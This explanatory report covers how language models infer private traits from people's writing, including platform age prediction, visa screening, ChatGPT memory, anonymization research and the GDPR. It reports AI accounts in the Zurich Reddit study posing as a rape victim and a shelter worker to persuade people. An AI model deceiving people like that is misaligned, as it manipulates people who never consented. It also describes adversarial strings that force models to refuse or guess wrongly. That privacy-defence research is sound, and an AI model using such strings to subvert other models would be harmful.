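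Lermen and colleagues give even less direct evidence on this point, because they did not test people on the same tasks. They say a skilled investigator would recognize the clues their models use, which is probably true of any one match. But comparing 987 profiles with 89,000 accounts means considering 88 million pairs. No team of investigators would attempt that, so at this scale a lower cost amounts to a new ability.

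The costs also differ greatly by task. Staab and colleagues paid four cents a profile to guess attributes, so doing this for everyone in a city of two million people would cost $80,000. Running the Hacker News agent on one account per person would cost $2 million to $8 million, and a full dossier on everyone, at about $100 each, would cost about $200 million. A government could afford any of these, but most companies would have to choose whom to investigate. Someone obsessed with one person could easily afford a single dossier.

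Having a person check the results is still expensive. Just reading a 12,800-word dossier takes most of an hour, and an hour of an investigator's time costs more than four times the agent's $16. Anyone who orders dossiers by the thousand will be tempted to skip this step, and the people described in them may never get the chance to correct errors, such as a cat listed as a sister.

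## Profiling by platforms, governments and researchers

Social networks and visa offices infer attributes to decide how to treat a person, such as which features they can use, which advertisements they see, or whether they may enter a country. These organizations usually know whose account or application it is, so they do not need to link posts to a name.

### Age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, when it is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about, so the estimate also depends on the text of private chats. Since August, the system has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a restricted version, according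 to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version limits content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. The system also applies the restrictions when its estimate is uncertain.

Meta makes more use of text. Its software reads posts, comments, bios and captions for clues to age, such as birthday celebrations or mentions of school grades, and also examines photos and videos, according to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). Some of these clues disclose age explicitly, while others, such as a school grade, require knowing how old students in that grade are. Instagram also considers which posts people linger on, who their friends are, and when they log in, according to Ortutay's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (2026). Login times can be a clue to age because someone who is never online during school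 hours is probably at school.

If a user seems to be under 13, Meta deactivates the account until its owner proves they are at least 13. If a user with an adult birth date seems to be a teenager, Meta moves them to a restricted Teen Account. Meta was already moving suspected teenagers to these accounts on Instagram in four countries, and in May 2026 it announced that it was extending the practice to Instagram in the EU and Brazil and to Facebook in the United States.

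YouTube also estimates whether users are under 18, regardless of the birth date they gave. According to Android Authority, the company says it considers activity on the site and the age of the account, and that watching Minecraft or anime is not enough for it to classify someone as a minor. YouTube does not list comments among its signals.

If ChatGPT wrongly restricts an adult, they can send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. They can also email OpenAI to object to the prediction. Meta accepts an ID too. The remedy works, but to correct the software's error, the user has to hand over a photo of their face or ID, which is more sensitive than most of the data the software used.

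### How often the age guesses are wrong

OpenAI had published no error rates for ChatGPT's age checks by August 2026, according to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Meta's May announcement gave none either, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) notes. The only figure for ChatGPT comes second-hand from Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time.

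Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes an outside test that went much worse. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, during and after school hours. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the restricted version, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies.

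If the system missed only 12% of minors, it would miss three independent accounts in a row about once in 580 tries. But these were new accounts, and the system may need more than a week of activity to classify them. The topics are also weaker evidence than they seem, because parents and teachers ask about middle-school homework too. Stating an age in the chat had no effect, however, and that is much harder to explain.

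There is even less evidence about adults whom the system takes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, but complaints alone don't show how often this happens. If nine in ten of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users are adults, misclassifying even 1% of those adults would restrict about nine million people.

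In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by US states over harm to children's mental health. Under the settlement, it will soon have to check the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the states that signed, and each method it uses may misclassify only a fixed share of minors as adults. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes the clause that sets these limits.

| Age of minor | Methods Meta licenses, after one year | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
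|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 to 17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |

EFF's summary gives 3% for the younger group under both kinds of method, but the clause allows 5% for Meta's own methods. The limits exclude minors who trick the system. The deadlines run from 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land, so Meta does not have to meet any of these limits until August 2027.

The settlement does not limit how many adults Meta may class as minors, so a program that classed everyone as a minor would comply. Meta has commercial reasons not to go that far, but the rule still shifts errors onto young adults. Suppose a system's age estimates are off by 3.4 years on average, like those of Sap and colleagues' word list on Facebook, and the errors follow a normal curve. To misclassify no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, the system would have to treat anyone with an estimated age below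 about 22½ as a minor. It would then misclassify half of all 22-year-olds and about a quarter of 25-year-olds.

Meta has far more information than a word list provides, so its errors should be smaller. It can also combine methods, and KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, concludes that no single age signal is sufficient. But whoever runs a system that makes errors has to choose which group those errors will affect.

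An adult mistaken for a teenager could face serious restrictions. By default, teenagers will lose access to both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging, and will be limited to two hours a day in total, not counting long videos. A 22-year-old who works nights might find the apps closed during every break. The settlement entitles people who say they are adults to a clearly visible appeal, a timely decision and an explanation. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it will treat that user as a teenager, whatever age they state.

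### Advertising

Advertisers mostly use broader inferences. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* that platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Google sort people into audience segments using what they click, like and share. Their writing is only one possible signal, and outsiders can rarely tell how much it contributes to a particular label.

Users can check some of what platforms infer about them. In autumn 2018, for *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center asked American Facebook users to open the page that lists the interests Facebook has assigned to them. About three-quarters had not known that the list existed. 59% said the categories reflected their interests, and 27% said they were not very accurate or not at all accurate. Of those to whom Facebook had given a political label, 73% said it was right. This evidence is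 old, and Meta has since removed many sensitive categories that advertisers could choose, but it is still useful because the users themselves judged the accuracy.

A wrongly inferred interest usually leads to an irrelevant advertisement, and users can remove some interests in their settings. More recently, companies have begun to use people's chats with AI assistants to choose advertisements. Meta started doing this with its assistant in December 2025, though it said it would leave out subjects such as religion, health and politics. ChatGPT's personalized advertisements can also draw on chats, according to Common Sense Media. OpenAI says it shows no advertisements to accounts it judges to be under 18, but a teenager mistaken for an adult may still see them.

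### What ChatGPT remembers

Chatbots also store information about their users. ChatGPT's "memory" saves short statements about a person and uses them in later conversations. These statements come from private chats, where people disclose things they would not post on Reddit, so findings about these statements don't show what a stranger could infer from someone's public posts.

Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of them had a total of 2,050 memory entries. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no command to save anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share in a larger set, where ChatGPT had made 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates without a user's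 command.

About 52% of the entries contained psychological detail, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. That figure includes a lot of harmless material, because almost three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, a category that covers ordinary preferences and goals. The 28% with personal data and the 7% with especially sensitive data may matter more. About 35% of the participants with entries had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is not to store such information unless the user asks. (GPT-4o did the labelling, and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.)

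Most entries record what users disclosed rather than inferences about them. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said and another 14% as following logically from it. It classified 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of those came from uploaded files it did not have access to. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana," which is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for someone else. Users who know the entries exist can read and delete them, which is a better remedy than most platforms offer.

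### Government screening

The US government has asked most visa applicants for their social-media usernames since 2019. In June 2025, the State Department announced that it would review the online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and told applicants to make their profiles public. That December, it extended the review to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas and to their families.

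According to press reports, the State Department instructed consular officers in 2025 to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government or founding principles. This requires inferring a person's attitudes from text. Human officers do at least part of this work, but Axios reported in March 2025 that the department would also use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, and would revoke their visas.

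Nobody has published an error rate for this screening, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. A guess about someone's age can be checked against a birth certificate. No record shows whether a person is hostile to a country's culture, and applicants have an obvious motive to deny it, so there is no independent answer to check the reader's judgment against.

Earlier attempts at automation went badly. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor*, a 2017 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the department had not set criteria for deciding whether its pilot programmes worked. After one pilot, the immigration service concluded that its software was not a viable way to screen applicants automatically, and that people were better at finding the right accounts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted software to predict which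 visa applicants would contribute to society or commit crimes, but dropped the plan in 2018 after 54 computer scientists and other experts objected that no such software could work. Today's language models process text far better than the software of 2017, but the correct answers needed to test their predictions are still missing, and the models cannot supply them.

Some individual errors are well documented. In 2012, border officers in Los Angeles detained a British tourist, Leigh Van Bryan, and sent him home after he had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant party. In 2019, officers in Boston turned away Ismail Ajjawi, a Palestinian student on his way to Harvard. He said they had questioned him about his friends' political posts. The government let him in about ten days later, after newspapers around the world had covered the case. Most people refused a visa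 get no such attention. They can apply again, but they may not learn which post counted against them.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used inferred traits to try to change people's minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-controlled accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes three kinds of reply:

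- Generic replies came from LLMs that saw only the post.
- Personalized replies came from the same LLMs, which also received the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another LLM had inferred these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

In each case, the LLMs wrote 16 candidate replies, another LLM picked the best, and an account posted it.

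Personalized replies won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8%, and community-aligned ones 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human commenters. The Decoder's subheading for these results, "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power", matches the observed rates, but the sample was too small to show that personalization helped. With 478 usable posts split three ways, the true difference between personalized and generic replies could plausibly be anything from 7 percentage points against personalization to 10 points in its favour. Reliably detecting a real difference of 1.2 points would have required nearly 16,000 posts in each group.

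They also did not report how accurate the inferred traits were. If the LLM guessed many of them wrong, personalization might have failed for that reason alone. They discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because those posts were later deleted, which could have affected the comparison.

Better arguments are only one possible explanation for the large gap between AI and human replies. 404 Media reported that some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. A false life story can be persuasive, and honest human commenters can't use one.

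The forum's users had not agreed to any of this. According to 404 Media, the instructions for the profiling LLM nevertheless stated that the users had given informed consent and that the LLM need not worry about privacy. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers abandoned the study. Users whom the LLM had profiled wrongly could not have corrected their profiles, because nobody had told them that the profiles existed.

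### Do traits make messages more persuasive?

Other experiments have had mixed results. Most of them asked people about their traits instead of inferring them, which avoids the errors a real profiler would make.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, showed Facebook advertisements to over 3.5 million people, having inferred how extraverted or open to experience they were from pages they had liked. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, which in some debates was given their age, sex, politics and other details. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages to 8,587 people, with or without such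 details. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 LLMs in conversations with nearly 77,000 people.

| Experiment | Source of the traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Inferred from Facebook likes | Up to 50% more purchases when the advertisement matched the trait |
| Salvi and colleagues | Self-reported | GPT-4 with traits beat human opponents in 64% of debates that were not tied |
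| Hackenburg and Margetts | Self-reported | Support rose 4.8 points with tailored messages and 6.2 with untailored ones |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Self-reported | Personalization added less than one point on average |
| Zurich researchers | Inferred from posts | 18.0% of tailored replies and 16.8% of generic ones won a delta |

The first two results are weaker than they look. The 50% increase in purchases was small in absolute terms, as one of the campaigns reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software decides who sees each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the message. In the debate study, the 64% compares GPT-4 with people, not with GPT-4 without the traits. Without the traits, GPT-4's advantage over people was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove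 that the traits made the difference.

The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues are much larger and compare tailored and untailored messages directly. In the first, the tailored messages did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second, training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, a far larger gain than personal details produced. An LLM may already write the argument that works best on most people, which would leave little for tailoring to improve.

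Inferred traits should help even less than self-reported ones. Suppose a message written for extraverts or introverts gains one point when it matches the reader and loses one point when it doesn't. Perfect knowledge of personality would then gain an average of one point per person. Peters and Matz's results imply that an LLM puts about 59% of people on the correct side of the median. Tailoring by its guesses would gain a point with 59% of people and lose one with the other 41%, for an average gain of 0.18 points. With a 69% success rate, roughly what GPT-4 achieved when inferring the party of Debate.org users, the average gain would be 0.38 points.

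These experiments mostly used a handful of broad traits and a single message or conversation, so they provide little evidence about what someone could do with a specific fact that a dossier might reveal, such as a recent job loss or a hidden affair. A fraudster would find one such fact more useful than a personality score.

### Harm from right guesses and wrong ones

A correct guess can expose someone or help another person manipulate them, but there is little evidence of manipulation through inferred traits. The Zurich accounts did change what people said they thought, but this doesn't show that the change lasted or harmed anyone. Using inferred traits added no detectable benefit. Deceiving people about who was arguing with them was wrong whether or not the profiles helped.

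Exposure is easier to demonstrate than harm, which often depends on what someone does with the information. Dash and colleagues show that ChatGPT's memory contains health details, which anyone who can open the account, such as a controlling partner, can see. They don't show that anyone has misused those details. With age prediction, the system acts on its own guess. EFF fears that under the settlement, correctly identified teenagers will lose access to posts about sexuality, abortion and reproductive health. This is a prediction, but Meta has removed such material under the same content rules before.

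Wrong guesses deny people access or put them under suspicion. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode loses some features until they prove their age, while a 13-year-old mistaken for an adult loses protection and has little reason to complain. Complaints are therefore a misleading guide to which error is more common. The border cases show that misread posts can have serious consequences, but a few cases over more than a decade don't show how often this happens. A refused applicant who never learns the reason can't report the mistake, and no government has published a count.

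Better accuracy would reduce these errors, but it would also make correct guesses more common, including those that people have good reason to fear. An appeal can help a 30-year-old whom Instagram mistakes for a teenager, but not a student whose posts do reveal their views on American foreign policy.

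## What users foresee, and whether rewriting protects them

Someone who doesn't want strangers to guess their income or home town can leave revealing details out of their posts, but most people find it hard to recognize which details are revealing.

### Spotting the revealing detail

*Beyond PII* surveyed 240 American adults, who each read four short comments from SynthPAI, the dataset of invented forum users. The researchers had picked 32 comments that were each supposed to reveal exactly one of the eight usual attributes. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely an LLM was to infer each attribute from each comment.

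Participants foresaw 48% of the inferences, counting an answer of "likely" or "very likely" as foreseeing one. Random clicking would have produced a rate of 40%. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants foresaw all four inferences, while 14% foresaw none, about the share expected from random clicking. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

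The researchers call this a little better than chance, which slightly understates how well participants did. A second score, which also counts attributes correctly ruled out, implies that participants dismissed about 68% of the attributes that a comment did not reveal. They therefore flagged at most 32% of those, compared with 48% of the attributes it did reveal.

Some of the participants' "mistakes" were also sensible. One comment begins "Turning 30 was chill for me" and mentions driving people around. The expected answer was only the writer's occupation, taxi driver, so participants who thought the comment also revealed the writer's age were marked wrong on age. In comments about occupation, age was the attribute participants most often flagged by mistake, and the researchers found this hard to explain.

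When participants learned the right answers, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four inferences and 28% were not concerned about any, but the comments were not their own. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from the users' own chats. The users were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or did not fit the use they expected.

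### Rewriting by hand

Participants in *Beyond PII* then tried to rewrite each comment so that an LLM could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, which had the same information and a simple prompt.

The researchers also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in text and replaces it with a placeholder or a vaguer term. Placeholders worked in 24% of cases and vaguer terms in 12%. These figures cover only the 78% of comments in which Rescriber found anything to change. They are also rough, since they match six and three comments out of 25. Rescriber's designers built it to remove explicit disclosures rather than indirect cues.

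To see which edits worked, the researchers classified 124 of the participants' rewrites, some of which combined several kinds of edit. They aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures, so success rates in this sample are much higher than the overall 28%. The last column corrects for this, assuming the sample was evenly split.

| Kind of edit | Rewrites | Worked in the sample | Rough rate among all rewrites |
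|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 36% | 18% |
| Deleting words | 41 | 63% | 40% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% | 43% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71% | 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% | 35% |

Paraphrasing was the most popular edit and the least effective, because it often keeps the cue. One commenter wrote that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". Changing "MBA" to "my degree" hid the commenter's education, but deleting "career-wise" did not. The differences among the other four kinds of edit are too small to mean much with so few examples.

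Participants sometimes rewrote text to hide personal information better than ChatGPT did. One comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace mentioned an executed monarch and ornate halls. ChatGPT only replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", and the inference model still inferred Munich. A participant rewrote the comment as a local ghost story about an executed man, which prevented the inference.

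A rewrite that removes all the useful evidence can also fail the test, because a lucky guess by the model counts as a failure. For example, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member" in a comment about travel photos, and the model still answered "married", on the grounds that people with families are often married.

### A social network that profiles its users

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) tried to teach people about profiling by profiling them. Their 262 participants thought they were testing a new social network. Each created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking posts and following other users, all of whom were bots. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and offered to have GPT-4o guess each participant's age, gender, region and personality. They produced reports for 218 participants.

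In a test before the study, GPT-4o inferred personal attributes from 100 single Reddit posts. It got the writer's sex right for 76% of posts and identified which of five age groups they belonged to for 41%. A smaller model trained on labelled posts scored 72% for sex and 66% for age group on a different sample. The paper gives no majority baselines, so GPT-4o's 41% could be worse than always guessing the most common age group.

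In the simulation, GPT-4o correctly guessed 78% of participants' genders and 43% of their age groups. Yu and colleagues call this a marked improvement and credit the extra information from likes and follows. But a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the people and texts were different. Some participants had typed their location into their profile, so some of the guesses about region required no inference.

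People who were more active on the site rated the guesses about them as more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.093, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The reported p-value of 0.0064 fits a sample of about 850 ratings, which suggests that the calculation treated each person's four ratings as independent. With 218 independent ratings, such a weak correlation could easily be due to chance. The trend also did not hold for people with more than 25 actions, many of whom had liked posts in bulk. Sap and colleagues' tests on shorter and longer texts are better evidence that more material improves the guesses.

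Afterwards, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online. The researchers did not check whether participants followed through, and suggest a follow-up study. Even people who are more careful may not know what to leave out. Nearly all participants had already described themselves as protective of their data to some extent.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Since people are bad at finding the cues, several research teams have handed the job to software. The oldest method is to remove named entities, such as people, places and dates, but Microsoft's tool for this left GPT-4 able to infer many Reddit users' locations. The team that ran that test, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, proposed a method called adversarial anonymization:

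1. One LLM reads the text, guesses the writer's attributes and explains which passages led to each guess.
2. A second LLM uses these explanations to delete the revealing passages or make them more general.
3. The first LLM tries again, seeing only the new version.
4. The loop ends when the first LLM can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one artificial example, a school principal who likes Belgian beer uses the word "yebo", Zulu for "yes". Microsoft's tool masked "Belgian", "afternoon" and "students" but left "yebo", so GPT-4 still guessed South Africa. Adversarial anonymization changed "yebo" to "indeed" and removed a mention of the coast. GPT-4 then guessed the United States, Canada and Australia.

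The researchers tested both methods on 426 of their real Reddit profiles. GPT-4's guesses were right 86.7% of the time on the original text and 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked it. Adversarial anonymization lowered accuracy to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Two rounds of rewriting with the explanations protected people better than five rounds without them. Software that only paraphrased the text gave little protection, which agrees with the results for human paraphrasers.

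Each round of rewriting loses some meaning. When 50 people compared artificial comments with their rewritten versions, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at 0.79 out of 1 after one round and 0.67 after three. The masked versions scored 0.47, and people found them much harder to read.

Some of the guesses behind the 41.6% accuracy on anonymized text would have been right without any text. Rewriting also cannot hide a cue that is the whole subject of a post. In one case, the rewriting had removed every mention of the writer's sex, but the model still correctly guessed that someone discussing shades of lipstick was a woman.

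The remaining correct location guesses were mostly of countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of the country labels right but only 1.3% of the city labels, compared with 24.6% of the city labels after Microsoft's masking. The city figure would matter much more to someone hiding from a violent ex-partner.

### Changing less of the text

Newer methods try to give the same protection with fewer edits. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) first have an LLM identify what a message is for, such as asking for advice or telling a personal story. The LLM then lists the cues to each attribute, decides how much of each attribute the message needs to reveal, and rewrites the cues that don't serve the message's purpose. A request for advice about a divorce would presumably still mention the divorce but could lose the name of the writer's suburb.

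The researchers compared this with older methods on two sets of Reddit-style text. An LLM scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Guesses right, first set | Meaning kept, first set | Guesses right, SynthPAI | Meaning kept, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Masking by Microsoft's tool | 41.1% | 0.79 | 49.9% | 0.73 |
| Paraphrasing | 61.4% | 0.94 | 57.9% | 0.85 |
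| Adversarial anonymization | 36.5% | 0.83 | 33.4% | 0.85 |
| Editing by purpose | 35.3% | 0.96 | 41.0% | 0.98 |

The new method kept more of the meaning in both sets, but on SynthPAI it protected people less well than adversarial anonymization did. Results vary even more between attributes. In the first set, the method reduced correct guesses about location from 59% to 10%, but about sex only from 89% to 73%, and it did not reduce correct guesses about income.

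Yan and colleagues add two kinds of guidance to adversarial anonymization. They use the internal weights of a small LLM to find the words it relies on most when guessing an attribute, and they ask another LLM to explain its reasoning step by step, quoting the text for each step. The rewriting model then focuses on those words and passages. On their small set of real Reddit comments, this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.6% to 30.0%. Ordinary adversarial anonymization reduced it to 41.4%, a difference of probably only eight guesses.

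The extra guidance helped less when the rewriting model was strong. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 525 artificial comments, GPT-4o inferred personal attributes correctly 28.4% of the time if the rewriting used the guidance and 39.0% if it did not. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the guidance made no real difference (26.7% with it, 25.7% without). The guided rewrites also scored lower for readability and faithfulness, by two points out of 100 in one comparison and eleven in another.

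All these methods usually involve sending the original text to an AI company, which exposes the information the user wants to keep private. To avoid this, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, used models small enough to run on a home computer. On its own, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model edited far too much because it flagged cues that were not there. The researchers therefore had the same model check whether each supposed cue was real before changing anything.

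On the artificial comments, rewriting without the check reduced correct guesses from 44% to 19%. With the check, they fell to 21%, but the score for preserving meaning was 7.1 out of 10 instead of 3.5. On real Reddit posts that disclosed health conditions, the check improved both privacy and the preservation of meaning.

### Making the model refuse or guess wrongly

Yan and colleagues also tried keeping the post unchanged but adding a string of words and symbols that makes an LLM refuse to guess. A program finds the string by repeatedly replacing parts of it at random and keeping any change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". It then does the same for a second word, such as "cannot" or "apologize". For models that answer anyway, a variant searches for a string that leads them to a wrong answer.

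The table shows how often two small models guessed correctly, including when the attacker tried to remove the string.

| Text given to the model | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| With the added string | 1.7% | 0% |
| With the string, after cutting off the last few characters | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| With the string, after GPT-4o removed odd-looking text | 23.6% | 33.9% |

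The result in the second row is impressive, but asking GPT-4o to tidy the text first restored nearly half of Llama 2's accuracy and well over half of Llama 3.1's. The search for these strings also needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so the researchers report no results for this method against GPT-4o or Gemini. Strings found for one open model often worked on related ones, but there is no evidence that they would stop a current commercial model. They would certainly not stop a human reader, who might also notice the gibberish at the end of every comment.

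Another approach adds false details to the text itself. In tests by Duan and colleagues, one such method, IncogniText, reduced correct guesses about the artificial comments to 12%, the lowest of any method. It also added invented information to about 65% of the comments. Some people may not mind false details about themselves, but anyone asking for medical or legal advice could get the wrong answer because of them.

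Rewriting can also mislead a model without removing the information. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately bad defence that swaps gendered words in patient descriptions from medical exam questions, so that "he" becomes "she" and "wife" becomes "husband". After the swap, the model assigned an average probability of 25% to the patient's true sex, and several common measures ranked the swap as the most private method they tested. When they told the model about the swap, the average rose to 77%.

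Anyone who is wrong three times out of four about an attribute with two values can be right three times out of four by reversing their answers. A false value chosen at random is safer because there is no fixed rule to reverse. Still, readers should be suspicious of a defence that pushes accuracy below chance.

### Stronger guessers

Most researchers test a defence against today's models, but the rewritten post may stay online for decades. Some also use the same model to guide the rewriting and to score it, so the score could miss cues that only other models can detect. Staab and colleagues checked for this by having other LLMs attack the text that GPT-4 had anonymized. After five rounds, GPT-4's scores overstated the protection slightly, by about four percentage points. But the models in that check were all of roughly the same generation and could not search the web.

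Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran a harder test. They took 53 interviews about AI use that a web-searching LLM had already traced to particular people, anonymized them in several ways, and had three newer models search for the interviewees again. This tests deanonymization, so the results can't be compared directly with those for attribute inference.

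| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Removing names and other identifiers | 26 to 40 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10 to 12 |
| Li and colleagues' method, AURA | 0 to 7 |

The ranges show how much the results depend on the attacker. Adversarial anonymization did much better than removing names, but about a fifth of the people remained identifiable. The method hides only the attributes on its list, and an unusual research project can identify someone whose age and home town are well hidden. AURA first has a web-searching LLM look for such details in each interview and adds them to the list. It then masks the risky passages, writes several replacements and chooses the safest. The versions that used open models did not use any of the three attackers to choose what to hide.

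However, the rewritten text kept only 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. That information paired facts about people's backgrounds with what they said, and those details often identify them. Neither AURA nor the other rewriting methods guarantee protection against a better model or an attacker who already knows something about the writer.

### Old posts and familiar habits

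Rewriting future posts does not remove personal information from past ones. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public archives, and editing or deleting the originals would not change those copies. Information about income and relationship status goes out of date, but a place of birth never changes, so one old comment can reveal it permanently.

A long posting history also gives a defence more chances to fail. If 20 posts each reveal someone's home city and a tool independently has a 95% chance of hiding it in each post, the chance that it succeeds in all 20 is only 36%. The profiles in the test of adversarial anonymization had at most about 700 words each, so the test provides little evidence about people who have posted for ten years.

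Writing style may also reveal personal attributes. Staab and colleagues left it out of their study because they consider guesses from style alone unreliable in practice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that LLM rewriting changes the style of personal narratives, including their function words and vocabulary. Some of the writer's habits may still remain. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested whether software could still match rewritten texts to their authors. On two of its three datasets, nearly all the rewriting methods left a similar risk.

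In *I Am No One* (2026), an LLM reads five samples of a person's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, to guide a paraphrase that hides those habits. This should help most against someone trying to link two accounts. It will do less to hide personal attributes, because many guesses about them depend on topic. For example, someone who posts every week about their local football team will still appear to live nearby, even if the paraphrase hides their writing style.

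## How the law treats inferred attributes

Rewriting a post can't hide every cue about its author, so people also depend on rules about what others may do with inferences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits some inferences unless an exception applies. California's privacy law generally lets companies infer personal attributes but gives people some rights over the results.

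### Personal data and profiling in the EU

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be secret or come from that person. A company's guess that an account's owner lives in Melbourne is therefore personal data if the owner is identifiable.

Under the GDPR, the owner of a pseudonymous account is identifiable if someone could find out who they are by means reasonably likely to be used. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) does not count means that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify owners for a few dollars per account, so probably many more accounts meet this definition now than when the GDPR took effect in 2018.

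Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, economic situation, interests or location. Most of the guesses that researchers have tested LLMs on fit this definition. Profiling is legal if the company has one of the six grounds in Article 6. Companies that have never dealt with the person usually rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against that person's rights. They must normally tell the person about the processing within a month of obtaining the data, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

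These rules do not apply to purely personal activity. Someone who pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity is probably exempt, though the company that runs the chatbot is not.

### When a guess gets special protection

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. It does not list age, income, home town or personality.

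The CJEU decided whether the ban extends to indirect evidence in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded environmental organization to declare private interests, including a partner's name, for publication online. The declaration did not mention sexual orientation, but readers can infer it if Mr X lives with Mr Y, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CJEU issue decision on special category data*.

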